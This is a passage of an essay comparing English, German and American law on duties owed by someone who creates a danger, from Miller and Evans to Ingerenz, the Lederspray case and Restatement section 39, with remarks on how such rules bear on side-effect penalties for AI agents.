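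This was a problem for the prosecution because assault requires an act, and all three appeal judges agreed that a mere omission isn't enough. The majority upheld the conviction anyway. Mr Justice James reasoned that driving onto the foot and staying there was a single act, which lasted until the wheel moved, so Fagan could form the criminal intention partway through. Mr Justice Bridge dissented, saying that Fagan had done "precisely nothing" after the wheel came to rest. The car rested on the foot by its own weight, and the constable would have been no better off if Fagan had climbed out and left it there.

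Bridge's account of the facts is hard to fault, but the limit James put on his own reasoning matters more for Miller. James contrasted Fagan with a motorist who accidentally runs someone over and then leaves him lying there, wanting him to suffer. The motorist's act is finished, though its results continue, so his later wish to hurt the victim can't turn it into an assault.

Miller's case is much closer to the motorist's than to the case of the foot, because his physical part in the fire ended when the cigarette fell. The Court of Appeal nevertheless treated everything from lying down with the cigarette to moving next door as one act. It added that by knowingly leaving the fire alone, Miller had in substance adopted what he did earlier. Ziff objects that the only way to avoid "adopting" a fire is to do something about it, so the adoption theory amounts to a duty to act. He also thinks it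 would be absurd to let a guilty mind attach to any process that is still running, such as a fire that goes on destroying property long after the person who lit it has finished.

Lord Diplock thought both theories led to the same result in Miller's case. He chose the duty theory because it was easier to explain to a jury. He would have preferred to call the duty a "responsibility", but later courts continued to use "duty".

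The choice between a continuing-act theory and a duty theory matters more than he allowed when the first act was innocent. A continuing-act theory has to make the innocent act part of the crime, so it fails if that act ended before the person had a guilty mind. A duty theory leaves the first act innocent and bases liability only on what the person did after discovering the danger. Stuart Babcock's *Cabining Criminal Omission Liability* (2025) gives the example of someone who accidentally knocks another person into a swimming pool. If he then lets the other person drown, the act of knocking them in is already over. Babcock concludes that criminal liability for creating a danger would probably not survive on a continuing-act theory, and that such cases would be left to civil claims for damages.

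The duty also assigns blame at a different point from the stepwise baseline, which penalizes an agent for opening the door but not for leaving it open. In *Miller*, the offence was failing to deal with the fire after starting it by accident, so a smoker who wakes up and puts the fire out has not committed arson.

### From a mattress to an overdose

In 1984 Smith generalized the decision into a principle, which Babcock quotes. It applies when someone's act endangers the person, liberty or property of another, or any other interest that the criminal law protects. Once he becomes aware of what is creating the danger, he has a duty to take reasonable steps to stop it from causing the harm. He need not have known at the time that his act was dangerous. (Whether a wholly blameless act should be enough is a separate dispute.)

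The principle already covered much more than fires, and English courts have since extended it. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Santa-Bermudez* (2003), a man told a police officer who was about to search his pockets that he had no sharp objects on him, and a hypodermic needle then injured her. The trial judge stopped the case because he found no positive act that amounted to an assault. The High Court disagreed, and complained of "quasi theological distinctions between acts and omissions". It held that a person who creates a danger "by act or word", and so exposes another person to a reasonably foreseeable risk of injury, may have committed the physical part of the offence once that injury happens. Prosecutors must still prove intention or recklessness.

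That is a large step from *Fagan*, where even the majority insisted that an omission could not be an assault. Part of the danger in this case came from a false answer, without which the officer would presumably have searched more carefully. The court's formula also doesn't separately require that the person discover the danger and then fail to deal with it, so his knowledge matters only as part of the mental element.

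*Evans* extended the principle to homicide. Gemma Evans bought heroin and gave some to her half-sister Carly, aged 16, who injected it herself. Carly's lips turned blue and she stopped responding. Evans knew the symptoms of an overdose because paramedics had once saved her from one. But she and their mother were afraid of getting into trouble, so they put Carly to bed and slept in the same room, and by morning Carly was dead.

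Because of an earlier House of Lords ruling, supplying the heroin could not itself make Evans guilty of manslaughter. The prosecution relied entirely on her failure to call for help, so it had to show that she had a duty to call. The trial judge told the jury that only supplying the drug could create that duty, not being Carly's half-sister or looking after her that evening. If the jurors had not been sure that Evans supplied it, they would have had to acquit her, even though she would still have stayed with Carly and decided not to call for help.

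They were sure, and the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. It held that a person normally has a duty to take reasonable steps to save a life when he has "created or contributed to the creation of" a situation that he knows, or ought reasonably to know, has become life-threatening. The judges added that Miller could also properly have been convicted of manslaughter if another squatter had died in the fire.

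This rule covers much more than Miller's case, in which he started the fire alone. In Evans's case, Carly chose to inject herself, and a dealer had sold Evans the drug. Ziff had asked in 1984 whether a trifling link would be enough when a danger has several causes. The word "contributed" makes that question more pressing, and the judgment sets no minimum contribution.

### What the person has to do

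The duty that Lord Diplock described begins when the person becomes aware of the danger. Ziff wanted courts to apply this requirement strictly for offences like arson, which require intention or recklessness. An accused could then answer that he honestly believed he had not caused the danger, that he had not foreseen the harm, or that he had thought his response reasonable. Ziff feared that without such defences, arson would become a crime of mere carelessness. The phrase "ought reasonably to know" in *Evans* is looser, but the charge there was manslaughter by gross negligence, which is already an offence of extreme carelessness.

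The person must also be able to do something about the danger, though calling for help can be enough. Miller had no means of putting out the fire, but Lord Diplock expressly included calling the fire brigade among the steps that may lie within someone's power. Evans needed only to telephone for an ambulance.

The person must take reasonable steps to prevent the harm, but doesn't have to guarantee that it won't happen. *Green v Cross* (1910), which Ziff describes, gives some idea of what is reasonable. A farmer set traps for vermin and found a dog in one of them. He went to ask whether it belonged to his neighbour, came back and did some chores, and only then told the police. The dog was in the trap for two hours. The majority held that magistrates could convict him of cruelty for the delay, but that whether he had done enough was a question of degree. The risk to the farmer also counted,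 and nobody suggested that he had to accept being bitten.

A person can break the duty and still not be guilty of the death that follows. In 2017 Ceon Broughton gave his girlfriend, Louella Fletcher-Michie, an illegal drug at a music festival. The prosecution argued that he owed her a duty to get medical help because he had supplied the drug and stayed with her as her condition worsened (summary by the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court, 2020). A jury convicted him of manslaughter. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because medical evidence that she would have had a 90% chance of surviving with treatment was not enough to prove that his failure to get help was a significant cause of her death (Rasiah, 2024, *Causation in homicide*).

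A criminal court must either convict or acquit, and it has to be close to certain before it convicts. A side-effect penalty that averages over possible outcomes would instead give an agent in Broughton's position about nine-tenths of the penalty for a death. Manslaughter law may therefore show when an agent should have an incentive to fetch help, but it is a poor guide to how strong that incentive should be.

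Another complaint is that Miller had no fair warning of his duty. Before *Miller*, no English court had declared a duty to put out an accidental fire, so he could not have looked it up. Ziff notes that any duty judges develop has this problem the first time they apply it. Reed and Sarahne think the problem persists, and call the duties English judges have created ad hoc and often opaque.

### Must an earlier act have caused the harm?

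Babcock argues for a firmer limit, under which a person should be criminally liable for failing to prevent a harm only if something they did earlier was a cause of it. He thinks courts already follow this rule nearly everywhere, except under some modern statutes that require people to help strangers or report crimes.

His argument starts from the number of things that everyone fails to do. A quarterback who throws a touchdown pass is also failing to eat a sandwich and failing to advance rocket science. A more serious failure is not giving money to a soup kitchen when the donation would have saved someone from starving to death. Under the usual legal test, conduct causes a harm if the harm would not have happened "but for" the conduct, so the missing donation is a cause of the death. If causation were enough for guilt, almost anyone who knew about hunger could be guilty of homicide.

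Legislators could avoid this result by listing the situations in which people must act. But Babcock objects that such a list would decide what counts as a cause by social convention. An earlier act gives the court something firmer, because acts exert physical forces on the world and omissions don't. This also explains why the supply of heroin mattered so much in *Evans*. (Whether having caused a danger gives someone a moral reason to deal with it is a further question.)

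The requirement of an earlier cause is a weaker limit than it looks. To explain why parents must protect their children, Babcock says that what parents do, starting with having or adopting the child, is a but-for cause of every outcome in the child's life. That is true, but introducing the parents to each other is also a but-for cause of those outcomes, and nobody thinks the person who did so has a duty to feed the child. The requirement may rule out complete strangers, but deciding who else has a duty still depends mostly on judgments about which causes matter.

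Babcock also sees a problem with timing. The law requires the act and the guilty mind to coincide, but here the person causes the danger before forming the guilty mind. His main answer is that creating a danger takes time, and for at least a moment the person is both creating it and failing to rescue the victim. That failure continues until the person forms the guilty mind, which connects it to the original act.

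This works for the swimming pool but not for Miller. Babcock accepts that people can omit only what they are physically able to do. The fire began after Miller fell asleep, so his failure to deal with it can't have started until he woke up, when he had already done his part in causing it. Smith's duty handles the case more simply, since it requires only that the person caused the danger and later knew about it.

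### The man on the railway track

The hardest case for Babcock comes from a standard American treatise, Wayne LaFave's *Substantive Criminal Law*. An unconscious man is lying on a railway track as a train approaches. A stranger who walks past may have no duty to move him. But if the stranger lifts him off the track, he may not put him back. If he does, and the train kills the man, the stranger is criminally liable for the homicide.

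Babcock recognizes that the answer depends on whether lifting the man and laying him back count as one act or two. If they are one act, it is not a but-for cause of the death, because the man would have died anyway, and the treatise's verdict then conflicts with Babcock's thesis. If they are two acts, the second one kills a man who was safe.

Counting two acts explains the verdict against the stranger better than physical causation does. Once the stranger stood clear of the rails with the man, the man would survive as long as the stranger did not put him back, and putting him back was a new decision. It would be different if the stranger had tripped over the man in the dark and lifted him an inch before he fell back, because the man would never have been safe and the stranger would not have made a second choice. Babcock's discussion of causation offers the other explanation. He accepts that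 courts convict people whose acts physically cause a death even if it would have happened without them, as when one gang kills a debtor whom another gang was about to kill. Laying someone in front of a train looks like a physical cause of this kind, however one counts the acts.

The vase on the conveyor belt has the same structure. The initial inaction baseline in effect treats the rescue and the return as one act, while the stepwise baseline with a rollout treats them as two. The treatise's position matches the stepwise baseline, even though the stranger had no duty to rescue anyone and the agent's task was to save the vase.

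Miller's case calls for the opposite comparison. When he woke, doing nothing meant letting the house burn, so comparing what happened with that outcome gives no reason to fault him for doing nothing. He looks responsible only when one compares the burning house with the house as it would have been had he never lit his cigarette there.

| Case | Compared with never having intervened | Compared with doing nothing at the last step | Legal result |
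|---|---|---|---|
| Miller leaves the mattress smouldering | A house burns that would have stood | No difference | Guilty of arson |
| The stranger lays the man back on the track | No difference | A man dies who would have lived | Liable for homicide |

Neither comparison alone gives both verdicts, but both fit a rule that holds a person responsible when either comparison shows a harm. The rule has to refer to harm rather than mere difference, because a rescue also makes a difference. If the stranger lifts the man off the track to safety, the world differs from one in which the stranger walked past, but no court would punish him for that. A judge can distinguish this rescue from a burned house because she knows that it is better for the man to be alive. Most side-effect penalties are designed to work without that kind of knowledge.

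## Does the duty arise when the dangerous act was blameless?

Miller had been smoking in bed, and Evans had given her half-sister heroin. Neither was wholly innocent when the danger began, so their cases don't show what a person owes after creating a danger while acting carefully and lawfully. The agent that has to open the front door to go to the store creates a danger in this blameless way.

German criminal lawyers use the word *Ingerenz* for dangerous earlier conduct that gives a person a duty to prevent the resulting harm. Most of them think the duty arises only if the conduct broke a rule. American tort law, which governs civil claims for injury, starts from the principle that the duty arises even if the conduct broke no rule, although courts seldom apply that principle.

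### Guarantors and bystanders

German law has two ways of punishing someone who fails to help. Section 323c of the Criminal Code applies to everyone. A passer-by who lets a child drown in shallow water commits this fairly minor offence in Germany but would go free in England. Section 13 is much more serious, because it allows a court to convict someone of manslaughter or bodily injury for doing nothing. *Das vorsätzliche Unterlassungsdelikt (Teil 1)*, Hefendehl's teaching material for Freiburg students, explains that section 13 extends these offences, which people usually commit by acting, to those who had a legal duty to prevent the harm and let it happen.

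German lawyers call a person with such a duty a guarantor. Everyone has to help, whether or not they created the danger, so the dispute over *Ingerenz* is about whether someone who created it counts as a killer if he doesn't help.

Heinrich (2024), a professor of criminal law at Tübingen, describes a theft in a forest on a cold winter evening. A is warming himself in a car when C steals a bottle of wine that A has left outside. A chases C and trips him, and C breaks his leg. A sees that C is helpless, but takes the wine and leaves, accepting that C may die. C freezes to death that night. Tripping the thief was lawful, because German self-defence law also covers property. If tripping him nevertheless made A a guarantor, A is guilty of manslaughter. Otherwise he is guilty only of failing to help.

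### Is it enough to have caused the danger?

Bernd Schünemann argued in 1974 that dangerous conduct never makes anyone a guarantor. According to Hefendehl's lecture *Das vorsätzliche Unterlassungsdelikt (Teil 2)*, Schünemann reasoned that a guarantor has to control the cause of the harm, and someone who starts a danger and lets it take its course has given up that control. He can still step in, but so can any bystander. Once C is lying on the ground with a broken leg, A can do no more for him than a passing hiker could. The stepwise baseline ignores the past in much the same way.

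Schünemann's opponents point out that some people keep control of the danger they create. If a man lets his dog run loose and it attacks someone, he can still call it back. This argument doesn't cover a fire or a broken leg, which can't be called back. They also argue more generally that it makes no sense to forbid people to endanger others and then let them stand by while a danger they created turns into harm. The criminal lawyer Claus Roxin tried to reconcile the two sides by including the later course of a danger in the responsible person's sphere of control, so long as he can still influence it. But that comes close to assuming the duty it is supposed to explain.

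Opponents of *Ingerenz* also say that the law already punishes the earlier act. This is unconvincing when the earlier act was careless and the later failure to help was deliberate. A driver who carelessly knocks a man down and then knowingly leaves him to bleed to death has done something much worse than drive carelessly. The objection also does not apply when the earlier act was lawful, because there was no offence to punish.

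Finally, they argue that the duty is too vague. The German constitution requires the law to define crimes in advance, and people could not predict their criminal liability if any earlier conduct might create a duty. Ziff made a similar complaint about *Miller*. The usual answer is that German courts and scholars have worked out criteria that make the duty predictable, though the courts' decisions on drivers and on a leather spray give some reason to doubt this.

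Other scholars, including Georg Freund and Rolf Herzberg, think that any conduct that raises the risk is enough to create the duty, even if it was lawful. According to Heinrich, German courts used to take this view too. The view fits how people ordinarily feel about harm they have caused, whether or not they did anything wrong.

Supporters of this view also rely on the rules of self-defence. German law allows a defender to use only as much force as he needs. They argue that it would be strange for the law to protect an attacker from an unnecessarily hard blow but allow the defender to leave him to die from a necessary one. A teaching case from FU Berlin, *Unterlassen Fall 2*, illustrates this with a man who lawfully hits a robber. The robber ends up in the water and can't swim. The man is a good swimmer and hears the robber calling for help, but walks off, saying that he doesn't help robbers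 as a rule.

German courts and most scholars now require the earlier conduct to have breached a duty meant to protect the interest now in danger. They argue that it would be contradictory to permit conduct and then make it the basis for heavier criminal liability. They also think a wider duty would treat defenders unfairly. If A became a guarantor by tripping the thief, C, then C's crime would give him a stronger claim to A's help than an innocent person with a broken leg would have. A would also face a manslaughter conviction where an idle onlooker would face only section 323c, even though A was defending the law.

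The arguments about fairness to defenders are strong, but they apply only to self-defence. A pedestrian hit by a careful driver hasn't attacked anyone. The argument about contradiction is more general, but the crime is the later failure to act, as in J. C. Smith's account of *Miller*, so there is no contradiction in permitting someone to drive and requiring him to stop after an accident.

Some German scholars therefore treat self-defence as a special case. One group holds that causing a danger is enough to create the duty unless the person was defending himself. Another requires a breach unless the person had a justification other than self-defence, such as acting in an emergency. If someone knocks over a bystander while running to save a child, the bystander isn't to blame for his injury and has a good claim to be helped. Heinrich records the standard objection to the first group, that causation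 alone is morally neutral and can't make anyone responsible. This is a fair objection to punishing people for everything they cause, but it is less convincing against a duty to call an ambulance.

### Two drivers

The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, applied the majority view to a driver who hit a very drunk pedestrian while keeping to the speed limit. Nobody could prove that the driver was at fault. He stopped and ran back but saw no one. He thought he had probably hit and badly injured somebody, but he drove on. The pedestrian was lying unconscious on the road, and a truck later ran over and killed him.

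The court held that the driver was not a guarantor, and Hefendehl agrees. The case is still a standard one and appears as *Normalfahrer* (normal driver) in a list of leading decisions from Universität Tübingen (2025).

Another driver hit a cyclist at night while doing about 120 km/h where the limit was 100. The cyclist may have swerved one or two metres into the driver's path just before the collision, and the driver could not have avoided him at 100 km/h either. The driver looked back, saw the man bleeding heavily, and drove home. The cyclist bled to death about two and a half hours later.

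The driver was not guilty of negligent killing, because keeping to the speed limit would not have prevented the accident. The Federal Court nevertheless held that he was a guarantor and guilty of attempted manslaughter by omission. It was enough that his speeding was directly connected with the accident. The court distinguished the two issues because negligent killing concerns blame for a result, while guarantor status concerns only whether he had a duty to act.

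(Immediate medical help might have saved the cyclist, but it wasn't certain to. That presumably explains why the offence was only an attempt. The charge of attempt gives German courts a way to punish a deliberate failure to help when they can't prove that help would have worked, which was the difficulty in Broughton's case in England.)

Most German scholars reject this decision. They object that the speeding made no difference to the accident, so the court in effect dropped the requirement of a relevant breach and made the driver liable because he happened to be breaking some rule at the time. The Federal Court has kept to its position. In a later ruling reported in HRR-Strafrecht, an online journal of criminal case law, the court said that a drunk driver's duty to help did not depend on whether a sober driver could have avoided the crash.

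The critics are right that the two decisions fit together badly. Each driver hit someone he could not have avoided by driving lawfully, suspected or knew that the man was badly hurt, and left him. The second driver was going 20 km/h too fast, but the accident would have happened anyway, and yet only he is guilty of attempted manslaughter. One could remove the difference by excusing the second driver from the duty, as the critics want, or by imposing it on the first. Imposing it on both seems better, since each left behind a man his own car had injured.

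### The burglar and the innkeeper

A textbook example about a burglar illustrates the requirement that the broken rule protect the endangered interest. He breaks into a flat, and the occupier falls down the stairs while looking for him and is badly hurt. The burglar runs away in fright, and the occupier dies. The burglar broke the law, but the law against stealing exists to protect property, not to prevent falls. So his breach doesn't make him a guarantor, and he has only the general duty to help.

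That result is debatable, because people who break into occupied homes make dangerous confrontations more likely, even if the ban on theft does not concern falls. As the example shows, much depends on which rule a court picks and how narrowly it reads that rule's purpose.

The Federal Court had an easier rule to apply in the case of an innkeeper who kept serving a customer he knew would drive home, though the man was already unfit to drive. On the way, the customer ran over and killed someone. The court would make the innkeeper a guarantor only if the customer was visibly no longer responsible for his actions. Under this rule, the customer answers for his own decision to drive as long as he is capable of making it.

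### A product nobody knew was dangerous

In the autumn of 1980, a German company began receiving reports that people had fallen ill after using its leather sprays. They had coughs, fever and trouble breathing, and doctors usually found fluid in their lungs. Some needed intensive care. The company changed the amount of silicone oil in one spray, then removed the oil, and later went back to an earlier resin supplier, but the reports continued.

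At a special meeting on 12 May 1981, the chief chemist told the managers that tests had found no sign that the sprays were toxic. The managers decided to commission outside tests and improve the warnings on the cans, and to consider a recall only if the tests revealed a real defect or a demonstrable risk. More people fell ill, and nobody ever identified the harmful substance. The company began a recall in September 1983, after the federal health authorities intervened.

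In its *Lederspray-Urteil* (1990), the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's Federal Court of Justice, upheld the convictions of four managers for injuring customers. Ten of the 42 injuries came from cans the company made or sold after the meeting, so the managers were liable for those injuries through their actions. The other 32 came from cans already in the shops, and the managers were guilty of causing these only if they had a duty to recall the cans.

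The court held that each manager had to do everything possible and reasonable to bring about a recall, and could not excuse himself by saying that the others would have outvoted him. It acquitted the chief chemist.

When the managers first sold the cans, nobody knew that the sprays were dangerous, so it is hard to say what they had done wrong. The court answered that the sale was "objectively" contrary to duty, because the law in principle forbids creating dangers that will injure people if nobody intervenes. Hefendehl objects that a legal duty is supposed to guide behaviour, which it can do only through what people could have recognized when they acted. If discovering a danger later is enough to make the earlier sale wrongful, the requirement of a breach of duty has lost its meaning.

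He is right about the reasoning. The careful driver also created a danger that injured someone, so the same argument would make the driver a guarantor unless an exception applied. But it would be hard to accept that a company that learns its product is filling people's lungs with fluid need do no more about the cans in the shops than a stranger would.

Lothar Kuhlen reached the court's result without calling the original sale wrongful. He bases the duty on his view that selling products is a generally dangerous activity. A manufacturer also knows far more about its product than anyone else and is much better placed to warn people. Schünemann would end the duty when the goods leave the manufacturer's hands, because a manufacturer has no legal power over a wholesaler who has already bought them. But the manufacturer can still issue a public warning.

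Fischer (2022), in *Die Garantenstellung aus Ingerenz*, also defends the duty. He argues that the duty can't depend on how the earlier conduct looked to the person acting under uncertainty, and he proposes a compromise that judges the conduct on as objective a basis as possible. This seems to support a recall even when the original sale was reasonable on the evidence at the time.

### Wrong but not to blame

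"Blameless" can mean that someone acted lawfully, or that they acted unlawfully but have an excuse. German law distinguishes sharply between the two, and on the majority view only a lawful act prevents the duty from arising.

Suppose a man is so drunk that he isn't criminally responsible for what he does. He knocks someone down and falls asleep next to him. When he wakes up sober, he realizes what has happened but does nothing, and the victim dies. He can't be blamed for the blow, but it was still unlawful, so he is a guarantor. Hefendehl separates blame, which concerns whether we can hold an act against a person, from the law's disapproval of the act. On this view, the law can give the man a special responsibility because of the blow even though it doesn't blame him for it.

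Excessive self-defence is more complicated. Suppose D attacks C, who panics and shoots D in the stomach when a shot in the arm would have stopped the attack. German law excuses people who use too much force out of fear, but the excess force is still unlawful. On the majority view, C is therefore a guarantor, but only for the additional danger created by shooting D in the stomach instead of the arm. In practice, C probably couldn't limit his help to that danger, because an ambulance crew would treat the whole injury.

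### Helping an attacker in Montana

Montana's Supreme Court had to decide whether someone who stabs an attacker in self-defence must then get help for him. Like other American states, Montana generally imposes no duty to rescue strangers, so if the defender has no duty to help the attacker, it may be that no one does.

Bonnie Kuntz and Warren Becker had lived together for about six years and were separating. By her account, she came home one night in April 1998 to find many of her belongings destroyed and the phone torn from the wall. Becker grabbed her by the hair, shook her and slammed her into the stove. She remembered pushing him away and going outside to cool off. When she came back, she followed a trail of blood to the porch, where Becker, who had been stabbed, was lying face down and did not respond. She took his car keys, drove several miles to a friend's house and called her mother.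 Within an hour of the stabbing, her sister-in-law apparently called the authorities. Becker was dead when they arrived.

Prosecutors charged Kuntz with negligent homicide for stabbing a man and failing to call for medical help. She argued before trial that if she had acted in self-defence, she owed him no help. Justice Nelson, writing for the majority in *State Ex Rel. Kuntz v. Montana Thirteenth Judicial District Court* (2000), rejected that as a general rule. He reasoned that a serious wound puts a person in peril whether it was inflicted by accident or in self-defence, so whoever inflicted it has a duty to help or to call for help.

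The defender's own safety, however, comes before this duty. She need not check her attacker's pulse or call an ambulance before she escapes, and until then she has the same status as an innocent bystander. The duty may "revive" only once she has fully secured her safety. She must also know the facts that make help necessary and be physically able to provide it. Even then, failing to call for help is a crime only if the failure caused the death and was a gross departure from reasonable care. If she was in shock, it may not have been such a departure. Because the prosecutors had put the stabbing and the failure to call into a single charge, a jury that found the stabbing justified would have to acquit her.

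Justice Trieweiler, joined by Justice Hunt, dissented on the revived duty. He thought it contradictory to permit deadly force and then require the person who used it to prevent the death. He also thought a person who has just fought off a violent attack is in no condition to work out when her duty begins. He denied that a jury could ever find that the failure to call, rather than the stabbing, caused the death, because there would have been no death without the stabbing.

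His point about causation is the weakest of these. If an ambulance would have saved Becker, the stabbing and the failure to call were both "but for" causes of his death, since he would have lived if either had not happened. But Nelson invited the objection by requiring that the failure to call be the cause "rather than" the use of force. The point about the defender's state of mind is better, and the majority answered it only in part by allowing that shock might excuse her. A later statute, Montana Code Annotated's *No duty to summon help or flee* (2025), provides that a threatened person need not call the police before using force, but it doesn't mention medical help afterwards.

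Montana's rule is broader than Germany's, since most German lawyers would say that a justified stabbing did not make Kuntz a guarantor. But she would still have the general duty to help under section 323c. Because that duty also covers people who are not guarantors, German lawyers can accept a narrow rule about who is one.

### The American continuing-risk rule

American civil courts can draw on a rule that explicitly covers innocent conduct, Section 39 of the third Restatement of Torts, published in 2012. The Restatements are summaries of the law that the American Law Institute publishes and that courts often follow. Section 39 applies when someone's earlier conduct, "even though not tortious" (meaning even if nobody could have sued over it), creates a continuing risk of physical harm. If the harm is of a type characteristic of the conduct, the person must take reasonable care to prevent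 or reduce it.

Nora Freeman Engstrom, in a 2025 review for Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss recent scholarship, gives several examples, including a car that suddenly stalls on the road. The driver must take reasonable care to protect other motorists, even if the breakdown wasn't his fault. In some conditions, though, it may be reasonable to stay put, and he then won't be liable for doing nothing.

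Another example comes from the first Restatement of 1934. Mel lends his car to his neighbour Fielding, reasonably believing that it is in good repair. That evening Mel's wife mentions that the brakes were sluggish earlier in the day. Mel doesn't tell Fielding, who crashes the next morning when the brakes fail. Mel did nothing wrong by lending the car, but he may be liable under section 321 because he later learned of the risk and could have warned Fielding. By the same reasoning, the leather-spray company would have had a duty to act when the reports came in, whether or not its first sales were wrongful.

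Section 322 of the second Restatement, from 1965, fits the German case of the drunk pedestrian almost exactly. It applies to someone who knows, or has reason to know, that his conduct has injured another person and left him helpless and in danger of further harm. He must take reasonable care to prevent that harm, whether his conduct was "tortious or innocent". A careful driver who knocks a man unconscious and leaves him on the road would therefore breach this duty if he had reason to know that the man was there.

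American law imposes the duty more readily here partly because the defendant has less at stake. A civil court orders him to pay damages, whereas the German driver faced conviction for a killing. In the leather-spray case, the Bundesgerichtshof warned against applying civil compensation rules in criminal law without examination.

The main limit in section 39 is that the harm must be a characteristic risk of the conduct. Suppose Bill takes his friend Mike to a basketball game, and Mike, distracted on the way out, falls down several rows of stairs. Mike would not have been there without Bill, but Bill has no duty under this section to help him, because falling down stairs isn't a characteristic risk of taking a friend to a game. The German requirement about the purpose of the broken rule limits the duty in a similar way, but it applies only when a rule was broken, whereas the American test can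 also apply to entirely proper conduct. The American test might also treat the burglar differently, since a court could well find that people getting hurt in the dark is a characteristic risk of burglary.

The American rule is broad but little used. In *The Paradox of Continuing Risk*, Cardi, Jenne and Villarreal (2025) count 31 jurisdictions that have adopted it, meaning that at least one court has applied it and none has rejected it. But according to Jotwell's review of a draft of the article, only courts in Texas and West Virginia cite the rule frequently, and fewer than ten cases rely on it in any other jurisdiction. In many cases where the rule could have applied, the courts debated at length whether the defendant had a duty and never mentioned the rule.

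Ignorance may partly explain why courts don't apply the rule. Lawyers don't argue for a rule that courts don't apply, which makes courts even less likely to apply it. Judges may also fear that the rule has no clear limits. Since most negligence cases involve a defendant who created a risk, the rule could in principle reach a very large number of people. Cardi, Jenne and Villarreal propose a further limitation that they hope will reduce the courts' resistance.

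### Is this a special duty at all?

Abraham and Kendrick (2019), in *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty*, think American law doesn't need a separate rule. They start from one of the Restatement's illustrations of section 39. A golfer looks around carefully, sees nobody and hits the ball. Someone then steps out from behind a tree into the ball's path, and the golfer has a duty to take reasonable care, which here means shouting a warning.

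Abraham and Kendrick compare the golfer with a driver who is driving carefully when a pedestrian steps into the road. Both are acting reasonably when a possible victim appears, and both then have to respond. Yet lawyers treat the driver's duty to brake as ordinary negligence law and the golfer's duty to shout as an exceptional duty to act. The Restatement distinguishes the two on the ground that under section 39 the risky conduct has ended while the risk continues. Abraham and Kendrick doubt that this distinction is usable. They ask whether a tugboat owner's decision not to fit radios is conduct that has ended or a continuing policy, and why it should matter.

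For ordinary negligence, the Restatement looks at a person's entire conduct and considers whether the same risk would have existed without it. The initial inaction baseline makes essentially the same comparison, and both have the drawback that someone must work out what would have happened otherwise. When a criminal attacks a customer at a shop in a dangerous area, for example, a court would have to determine whether the customer would have run an equal risk somewhere else if the shop had been closed.

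Their argument is persuasive for the golfer. It also settles the red-light case, because the agent is driving throughout and braking is part of driving carefully. It is less clearly right when the first event is over. The unconscious pedestrian was in danger from a truck, and the driver who had hit him was no longer driving towards him. One can still call the driver's duty to go back for him part of driving carefully, but that does little to explain why the driver has the duty.

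Their view might also explain why courts so rarely cite section 39, since a court that already applies ordinary negligence law doesn't need a special rule. But that can't be the whole explanation, because in many of the cases that Cardi, Jenne and Villarreal found, the courts treated the existence of a duty as a serious question.

The table compares the conditions in these rules with those in *Miller* and *Evans*. Anyone writing a similar duty for an AI agent would have to decide on each condition.

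| Condition | English criminal law | German criminal law, as the courts apply it | Montana, after self-defence | American continuing-risk rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causation | The person created the danger or contributed to it | Earlier conduct made the harm a likely prospect | The person inflicted the wound, and the failure to get help caused the death | Earlier conduct created a continuing risk |
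| Fault in the first act | Not needed on Smith's principle | Unlawful conduct, but not personal blame | None | None |
| Kind of harm | Harm to any interest that the criminal law protects | Harm that the broken rule exists to prevent | Death from the wound | Physical harm characteristic of the conduct |
| Knowledge | Awareness of the danger, or for gross negligence, good reason to be aware of it | Depends on whether the offence requires intention or only negligence | Knowledge of the facts that call for help | Under section 321, the person realizes the risk or should realize it |
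| Ability | Reasonable steps within the person's power, including a call for help | Whatever is possible and can reasonably be expected | Physical ability, once the defender is safe | Reasonable care, which may mean doing nothing |

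## Why should the person who made the danger owe more than a bystander?

A court can say, without further justification, that Miller had to deal with the fire because he started it. Moral philosophers ask why starting it should matter, since by the time he woke up, the fire was burning by itself and anyone else in the house could have called the fire brigade just as easily.

The question is awkward for deontologists, who believe that some acts are wrong even when they would lead to the best results. Most of them accept the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Unruh (2021), in *Letting Climate Change*, illustrates the doctrine with two cases. In one, somebody pushes a boulder, which rolls over a man and kills him. In the other, the boulder is already rolling towards the man, and somebody who could stop it does nothing. Justifying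 the push takes a much stronger reason.

The doctrine doesn't imply that letting someone die is always less bad than killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* illustrates this with philosopher Warren Quinn's comparison. The police need less justification than other people to enter your home, but when they break in without any justification, it is at least as bad as an ordinary burglary.

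### The poisoned teapot

Ingmar Persson, in a 2013 book, and Jason Hanna, in articles soon afterwards, described cases that seem to be neither doing harm nor merely allowing it. In one of Hanna's cases, a woman puts a lethal dose of poison one morning in a teapot that a man drinks from every afternoon. Suppose she regrets it while she still has time to warn him.

She can still avoid killing him by warning him. If she says nothing and he drinks, she will have killed him, although her silence would not itself be a killing. Philosophers call such silence letting oneself do harm, which means failing to stop a harmful process that one's own earlier action started.

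In Hanna's version of the case, the poisoner is on her way to warn the man when she passes two strangers drowning in a shallow pond. She has time either to save them or to warn him. A passer-by with the same choice should presumably save the two, but most people think the poisoner must warn her victim.

In another version, two people are about to drink from the pot. The poisoner can reach them in time only by driving over a stranger trapped on the road. Most people think she must not do it, even though two people will then die of her poison.

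Each verdict seems right, but they are hard to combine. The difficulty can be set out as four claims:

1. Failing to warn the victim is either doing harm or merely allowing it.
2. If it is doing harm, the poisoner may kill the stranger on the road, because she would be killing one person instead of two.
3. If it is merely allowing harm, she should save the two strangers in the pond, because she would be letting one person die instead of two.
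4. She may not kill the stranger, and she should not leave her victim to die for the sake of the two in the pond.

At least one of these claims must be false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Hanna thinks the usual defences prove too much. Arguments that letting oneself do harm is worse than merely allowing harm tend to imply that it is as bad as doing harm, and arguments that it is less bad than doing harm tend to imply that it is no worse than merely allowing harm.

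### Is failing to warn part of the killing?

One answer is that the poisoner starts doing harm when she poisons the tea and continues for as long as she fails to warn the victim. The Court of Appeal used similar reasoning to uphold Miller's conviction. Thomson (1985) gives this answer some support in *The Trolley Problem*, where she observes that some killings include letting the victim die. This happens when the fatal act takes time to work and the killer could step in but doesn't.

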